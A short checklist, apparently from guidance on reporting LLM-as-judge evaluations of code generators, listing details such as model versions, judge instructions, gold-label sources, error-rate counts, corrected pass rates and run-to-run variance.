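- the exact releases of the generator and the judge, any known relation between them, and who wrote the rubric, references and test items;
- the judge's full instructions and settings, including what it saw besides the draft;
- how many drafts the generator produced, how many failed to compile, and whether the score counts one attempt per request or the best of several;
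- where the gold labels came from, how the team chose which drafts to label, how often human experts disagreed, and how many labels a model supplied;
- the four counts behind the error rates (faithful and faulty drafts, accepted and rejected), separately for each generator;
- the raw pass rate next to the corrected one, with the method of correction and a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of labels;
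- for a comparison of generators, J for each of them and the result of any test for favouritism, with its counts;
- how many times the team ran the generator and the judge, how much the results varied, and what it did with missing or unreadable verdicts; and
- the date of the labels, and any change to the generator, judge or instructions since then.
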